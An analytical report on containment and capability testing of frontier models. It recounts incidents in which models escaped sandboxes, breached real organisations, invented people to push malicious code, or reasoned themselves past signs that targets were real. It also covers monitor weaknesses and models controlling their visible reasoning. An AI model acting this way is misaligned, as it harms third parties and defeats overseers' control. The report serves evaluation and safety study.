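To test the system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July. The system raised an alert about half an hour after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. If staff had taken the full 30 minutes to decide, they could still have stopped the models more than 29 hours before the breach. But OpenAI built the system after it knew about this incident, so the replay is weak evidence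 that it would catch a different one. A quicker attack might also finish before staff could stop it, since the alert and the decision could together take about an hour.

In September, OpenAI's isolation failed again when a research model in training got past its network restrictions and gained limited internet access. The new monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, much sooner than OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

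### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in six of these runs. All six took place in or through an environment run by Irregular. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

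The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions. They still had their safety training, and Anthropic specifies that they were not helpful-only. They behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real:

| Version | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Breached one organisation in four runs and reached several hundred rows of production data | Recognised that the system was real but continued |
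| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The newest model was the only one to stop, but Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but later put more weight on the models' own behaviour, including their recklessness and motivated reasoning. It also acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added a deliberately misconfigured hacking challenge that the model can't solve without breaking the rules.

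Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what these models did. Refusal training gave little protection because the models had instructions to attack a target and mostly believed the exercise was fictional. The incidents are therefore evidence that switching off classifiers without good containment is dangerous, but they don't show how much more dangerous a helpful-only version would have been.

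Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reports that Meta also linked a similar incident to tests run by Irregular. When several developers use the same evaluator, one weakness in its procedures can affect them all.

### AISI's tests with classifiers off

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access so that the models could download tools and work under conditions like those of a skilled human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs.

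Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread across 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are a poor estimate of how often the models would do this elsewhere, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the actions came from a single sustained effort.

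In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to support the submission. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says several attempts nearly succeeded and failed because people were vigilant.

The activity took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI noticed it only when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the 28th. It stopped all the runs within an hour. It was not monitoring the test itself, and it had not explicitly told the agents not to use the internet against real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules. AISI thinks this contributed, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

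AISI says the configurations it tested are not commercially available. But Anthropic says some of its partners also use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, so the risk may extend beyond evaluations.

In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on. According to The Next Web, AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with the cyber classifiers off, and it carried out these attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The targets were simulated, so the test put no real organisation at risk.

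AISI's result seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Both results could be right, because a model that usually stays within its limits on ordinary coding work may still exceed them during a hacking exercise. A developer deciding how to contain a hacking test should give more weight to AISI's result, because it came from conditions closer to such a test.

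### Conditions for running the test

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published practices for outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It has asked all these organisations to commit to the practices and says it follows them too. OpenAI and AISI have adopted many similar measures.

The first containment measure is to keep the test off the live internet. Anthropic's default is a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment whose only outside connection is to the service that runs the model. The evaluator has to verify this isolation before every evaluation. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its instructions. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access, which used to be the default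 in its cyber tests.

OpenAI has moved its frontier training and evaluation to offline environments, which it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It used its strongest models to attack these environments, and the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and reach the internet. OpenAI therefore combines isolation with alignment and monitoring, as it explains in its November 2026 post, *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to ITHome's summary, the company can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

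Anthropic wants outside evaluators to check their sandboxes by having the model look for weaknesses and try to escape, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Ideally, they should do this inside a second sandbox. They also have to confirm that the model can solve each challenge without breaking the rules.

Prompts should specify which systems the model may target and which actions it may take, and should state limits as instructions. In the runs that led to the three breaches, Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access. This was false, so Claude had reason to question whether the systems it found were real. An instruction not to use the internet would have been clear even with the connection open.

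Anthropic also requires a monitor that follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the test. If the model goes outside the agreed scope, the monitor must end the run and alert a person. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI found Astra better than Sol at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Reading the reasoning of a model like this may therefore become less useful, and the record of its actions and traffic matters more.

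Monitoring systems can have flaws. METR and Redwood found a weakness in OpenAI's system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

A sandbox doesn't protect the weights from theft, so they need separate security. Anthropic has cut the number of staff and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints. For the embedded review, OpenAI accompanied the METR and Redwood researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the premises.

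### What containment costs independent testing

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It paused the internal ones only briefly, but external tests of pre-release models stopped for "several weeks", Reuters reports. Anthropic announced on 31 August that the external tests had resumed. For most of that time, only Anthropic could test the hacking ability of its unreleased models. The pause was a reasonable response to the breaches, but a developer that wanted to release a model during such a pause would have to rely on its own results.

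Containment can also lower scores. Suppose an evaluator runs a hacking test 100 times. The model succeeds in 12 runs, and the monitor stops another 8 for going out of bounds. The score is 12%, but the model might have succeeded in up to 20% of runs without the monitor. Evaluators should therefore report stopped runs separately, as they should with refusals. An offline model may also score lower because, unlike a real attacker, it can't look things up or download tools. Evaluators can supply offline copies of common tools, though they can't easily predict everything a capable model might use.

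The conditions are also expensive to meet. A large developer can afford a second sandbox, long checks before each test and staff who respond to alerts at any hour, but a small nonprofit may struggle to. It could work inside the developer's environment instead, as METR and Redwood did, but the developer would then control the equipment and might limit what the nonprofit could publish.

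## Writing and judging the inability claim

Most outsiders see only what the developer writes about a test. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies usually didn't explain why their results indicated safety. OpenAI reported that its o3 model did well on one biology test and matched or beat the expert baseline on three others, but concluded that o3 had not reached the High threshold, without saying what results would have led it to the opposite conclusion.

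### What the report has to state

To judge an inability claim, a reader needs six pieces of information.

1. Which version the evaluator tested, which checkpoint it came from, and how that checkpoint relates to the released model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* identifies its main test model as a "representative launch candidate".
2. Which safeguards were missing, with refusal training and outer classifiers listed separately. Labels are not enough. SecureBio's screening-evasion score of 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra has appeared under both "helpful-only" and "railfree".
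3. How often the version still refused on the test itself, since a low refusal rate on some other set of requests may not carry over.
4. How the evaluator scored refusals. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and refuses 20, it scores 50% when refusals count as failures, 62.5% when the evaluator leaves them out, and 70% when they count as successes.
5. How the version's abilities compare with the release candidate's on similar harmless work, including the margin of error.
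6. What score would have counted as dangerous, and how many attempts the model got. Google DeepMind's score on an AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts, according to Stein-Perlman.

The developer should set the threshold before the test and explain any later change in how it uses the results. Stein-Perlman points out that Anthropic called its version of LAB-Bench, the set of biology questions, too saturated to rule out danger in Claude Sonnet 3.7. For Claude 4, Anthropic reported scores below the threshold without mentioning this earlier judgment.

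These six items mostly help readers judge whether the model tried and whether it failed by a wide enough margin. The report also has to describe the prompts, tools and training that helped the model do its best. Meta's evaluators once got 5% on a set of hacking tests where other researchers, with better elicitation, got 100%. Stein-Perlman notes that the model turned out to lack dangerous hacking abilities, but Meta's tests had not shown that.

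### What existing rules and standards ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its second draft, which Bowen and colleagues quote, called for comparing a model's risk "both with and without safety and security mitigations".

Under Measure 3.5 of the final text's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, developers give independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations. The measure's example of the second is a helpful-only model, if one exists, so it doesn't itself require developers to make one. It applies to monitoring after release and exempts models that count as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one.

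Two other parts of the chapter support the list above. Measure 7.2 calls for the developer to justify why the risk is acceptable, give its safety margins, and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Appendix 3 calls for elicitation strong enough to minimise both sandbagging and underestimation of the model's ability.

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025 for chemical and biological tests, is closer to a checklist. Developers who follow it report the version they tested, the safeguards that were active, the methods they used to bring out the model's abilities, and the evidence that would have changed their conclusion. The AI Evaluator Forum has a separate standard for outside evaluators, AEF-1, and SecureBio's full report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a review against it.

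US guidance is also voluntary. In January 2025, the standards agency NIST issued a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). Its objectives include measuring the risk of misuse and being transparent about it. California's SB 1047 would have been binding, but the governor vetoed it. Bowen and colleagues note that even this bill did not explicitly require test results from both before and after safeguards were added, although official guidance under it might have.

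Governments can also ask to see evidence that developers don't publish. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets authorities evaluate general-purpose models themselves, through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. When a developer shares results with a government institute in confidence, Bowen and colleagues want the developer to publish at least whether the model crossed each threshold, and the institute to publish a summary.

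### Four combinations of ability and refusal

A claim about ability does not cover how well the released model refuses. Bowen and colleagues combine the results on ability and refusal to decide what a developer can do with a model.

| Dangerous ability before safeguards | Refusals after safeguards | What the combination permits |
|---|---|---|
| None found | Strong | Probably safe to offer through an interface or to publish the weights |
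| None found | Weak | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before it releases a more capable model |
| Found | Strong | May be safe through a restricted interface; the developer should keep the weights private and secure, and offer fine-tuning only with highly reliable safeguards |
| Found | Weak | No release of any kind until the safeguards are stronger |

A model's place in this table depends on where the developer sets the danger threshold. In the chemistry study, GPT-4o scored 70–75% and complied with half of the dangerous requests. If the threshold is 60%, GPT-4o belongs in the bottom row, and OpenAI would have to strengthen its safeguards before any release. It belongs in the second row if the threshold is 80%, and its weak refusals would then be a problem mainly for future models. A developer that set its threshold after seeing the scores could therefore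 choose which policy applied to its model.

For a developer that plans to publish the weights, the top row also assumes that the ability test included harmful fine-tuning.

Some people think one of the two tests can be enough, because tests exist to support a safety case, and a safety case needs only one convincing reason why a model is safe. On this view, the developer can stop testing if the helpful-only version can't do the dangerous task, since it then makes no difference whether the released version would refuse. The developer can also stop if the released version refuses reliably, since users won't be able to use its underlying ability.

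Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should also inform longer-term strategy. Refusal rates show whether the developer's safeguards will be ready when a later model is dangerous, and ability tests help the developer plan for when those safeguards fail. This is a good reason to run both tests, but in giving it they largely concede that a sound inability claim about the present model doesn't need support from refusals.

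An inability claim is hard to verify because a better prompt or tool may reveal an ability that the test missed. If the claim is wrong, refusals may still give some protection, but testing only the railfree variant can't show whether they work. For example, SecureBio found that an early classifiers-off variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the screening-evasion requests. In some cases, the model replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and then helped with evasion anyway, so a user could have applied the same advice to the original sequence.

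A test without safeguards can be enough to support an inability claim, but a developer that fails to establish inability needs to test the model with safeguards before releasing it. Testing without safeguards also creates a security risk, since the developer may have to make a helpful-only version that it would not otherwise have made.

### A claim based on 22 of 50 tasks

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to claim that its model scores below a danger threshold of 50% on a set of 50 tasks. It tests a helpful-only version, which solves 22 of the tasks, or 44%. The developer writes that the model "scored below the threshold".

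The statement is true, but it doesn't support the claim. The 50 tasks are a sample of all the similar tasks that an attacker might need help with, and the model may have done unusually badly on this sample. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives the range of true success rates that are compatible with the result:

limits = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured success rate (0.44), n is the number of tasks (50), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The limits are about 31% and 58%. The true rate could easily be above 50%, so the claim fails even if the version never refused and lost none of its abilities in training.

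The result doesn't show that the model is dangerous either, because most of the range is below the threshold. The developer can say only that it has not ruled out the dangerous level.

To see what result would have supported the claim, suppose the developer has compared the helpful-only version with the release candidate and ruled out a loss of more than 5 percentage points. It then adds 5 points to the upper limit as a rough allowance for any such loss.

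| Tasks solved | Measured score | Upper limit | Upper limit with 5-point allowance | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 of 50 | 44% | 58% | 63% | No |
| 18 of 50 | 36% | Just under 50% | 55% | Only if there was no lost ability |
| 15 of 50 | 30% | 44% | 49% | Yes, narrowly |

Refusals reduce the number further. If the version refused two tasks and the developer cautiously counts them as solved, the model can have solved no more than 13 of the others.

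If the model kept scoring 44%, the developer would need about 270 tasks to put the upper limit below 50%, or about 9,500 with the 5-point allowance. Rather than run that many, the developer would do better to make a helpful-only version with less damage, or at least to measure the damage more precisely.

A version of the claim that the evidence could support might read as follows:

> We tested a helpful-only version made from the release candidate, with all classifiers off. It solved 13 of 50 tasks in one attempt each and refused 2, which we count as solved. On harmless tasks of the same kind, we can rule out a loss of more than 5 points compared with the release candidate. Including that loss, the upper limit on its success rate is 49%, which is below the 50% threshold we set before the test.

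The developer would still have to argue that the tasks represent the real threat and that attackers couldn't get much better results with other tools or more attempts. But readers could check the arithmetic and see how narrow the margin is. If the developer published only whether the model crossed the threshold, readers couldn't tell this result from the original 22 of 50.

### Treating a threshold as crossed

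If a developer can't rule out that a model has reached a dangerous capability level, it can act as though the model has. This is called precautionary classification. The developer applies the stronger safeguards that the level requires and no longer has to show that the model is below it.

OpenAI took this approach to biology in 2025 and to hacking in August 2026, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. GPT-6 Astra did well enough in early tests that OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI called this a preliminary assessment, not a classification, but paused any work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. It later classified the model as Critical.

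This caution can keep useful capabilities from defenders. After the classification, OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced hacking abilities only to a group of testers at first, with wider defensive use to follow. If the model had actually been below Critical, defenders would have lost some of its help unnecessarily. But the opposite mistake could give attackers a Critical-level model with weaker safeguards, so it makes sense to require stronger evidence for the lower classification.

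Once a developer treats one threshold as crossed, it has to show that the model is below the next. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both count as High in biology, so OpenAI needs an inability claim only for Critical. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 lists separate tests for High and Critical. OpenAI has no hacking threshold above Critical, so it has no inability claim left to make in that area and has to rely on safeguards and containment.

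Treating one model as possibly dangerous doesn't establish whether a smaller one is dangerous too. In 2025, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly dangerous in biology but said Claude Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. Stein-Perlman objects that Anthropic repeatedly described Sonnet 4 as less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 lacks dangerous abilities.

### Claude Opus 5 below CB-2

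Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known biological or chemical weapons, so it only has to show that the model can't replace the experts needed to develop new ones. The model's system card only partly meets the six requirements.

| What the report should state | What Anthropic discloses for the automated biology tests |
|---|---|
| Version and checkpoint | Several snapshots, with only the highest score reported |
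| Missing safeguards | One version was helpful-only, but the card describes such versions inconsistently |
| Residual refusals | No rate |
| Scoring of refusals | Taking the highest score limits their effect without measuring it |
| Comparison with the release candidate | No separate scores for the two versions |
| Threshold | A description of what a CB-2 model could do for a well-funded team |

The automated tests don't clearly separate Opus 5 from a model at the CB-2 level, and Anthropic skipped the expert red-teaming and human trials that might have done so. This is probably a bigger weakness than the missing refusal rate, because Anthropic's transcript review gives some evidence that the model tried.

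Anthropic relied instead on its comparison with Mythos 5. If it has good evidence that Mythos 5 is below CB-2, and Opus 5 is no better at the relevant work, then Opus 5 is also below CB-2. The published comparison is too limited to establish this, though it may well be true. Having experts work with a helpful-only version of the final model would support the claim better than another set of automated scores.

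### GPT-6.2 Astra below Critical in biology

For GPT-6.2 Astra, the outside evidence is more detailed, and SecureBio supplies most of what the list requires. It tested several variants built on one checkpoint and states which biological safeguards each had. The railfree variant refused nothing on the screening-evasion test. SecureBio reports that it excluded refused answers from its knowledge-test scores.

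SecureBio's results also give some indication that changing the safeguards didn't damage the model. Four of the variants scored between about 59% and 62% on the Virology Capabilities Test. All four were far above the expert average, but that doesn't show that they reached Critical.

Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new model's results were mixed:

| SecureBio test | Change from GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
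| Virology Capabilities Test, old and updated versions | About 3 points higher, at roughly 61% on each |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Modestly higher |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Lower |
| World-Class Biology, on highly specialised knowledge | Lower |
| Evading DNA screening, railfree variants | 69.8%, down from 72.8% |

Refusals can't explain the lower screening score, because the railfree variant didn't refuse. They probably don't explain the two lower knowledge scores either. The lower scores could be due to chance, a real loss of ability, or sandbagging. SecureBio saw no distinct step change in biological capabilities overall.

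The large improvements that Sequitur Research found came from a different kind of test. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of it. In a simulated laboratory, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on its own results, work that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. It had to operate instruments, handle samples and recover from mistakes without further guidance.

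OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous new ideas using a railfree version of the model. They concluded that the model was weak at open-ended thinking about biological threats and struggled to combine known concepts into new scenarios.

These findings may be compatible, because a model can get better at running a laboratory without learning more virology or having more original ideas. OpenAI's claim depends on how each result relates to the Critical threshold. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model can reach Critical by helping an expert develop a new threat, or by carrying out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory tools and equipment.

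The two experts' finding is only partial evidence about how much the model could help an expert. They were told to use minimal, open-ended prompts, like an adversary without specialised knowledge who is looking for ideas. An expert who already had a dangerous idea would ask more precise questions and might get much more useful help. The details are also secret, for good reason, so readers have to rely on the verdict that OpenAI quotes.

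Sequitur's test comes closest to making a threat without human intervention, so its result is the hardest to reconcile with a confident claim of inability. The simulation assumed a well-equipped, advanced facility, and success in it doesn't show that the model could run a real one. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for concern on this test, so even a large improvement can't show whether the model has reached Critical.

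OpenAI has two other exploratory tests relevant to new threats. In the first, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. In the second, the model develops new methods in computational biology, and OpenAI grades their accuracy and novelty separately. Both are closer to original research than a virology quiz is, but with only 21 results, the first can detect only large changes in ability.

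The claim about GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore better documented than the one about Opus 5, particularly on refusals, but it has a gap where the evidence of progress is strongest. OpenAI could narrow that gap by setting a threshold for the laboratory simulation before testing the next model, and by having the experts repeat their exercise with the detailed questions a specialist would ask.
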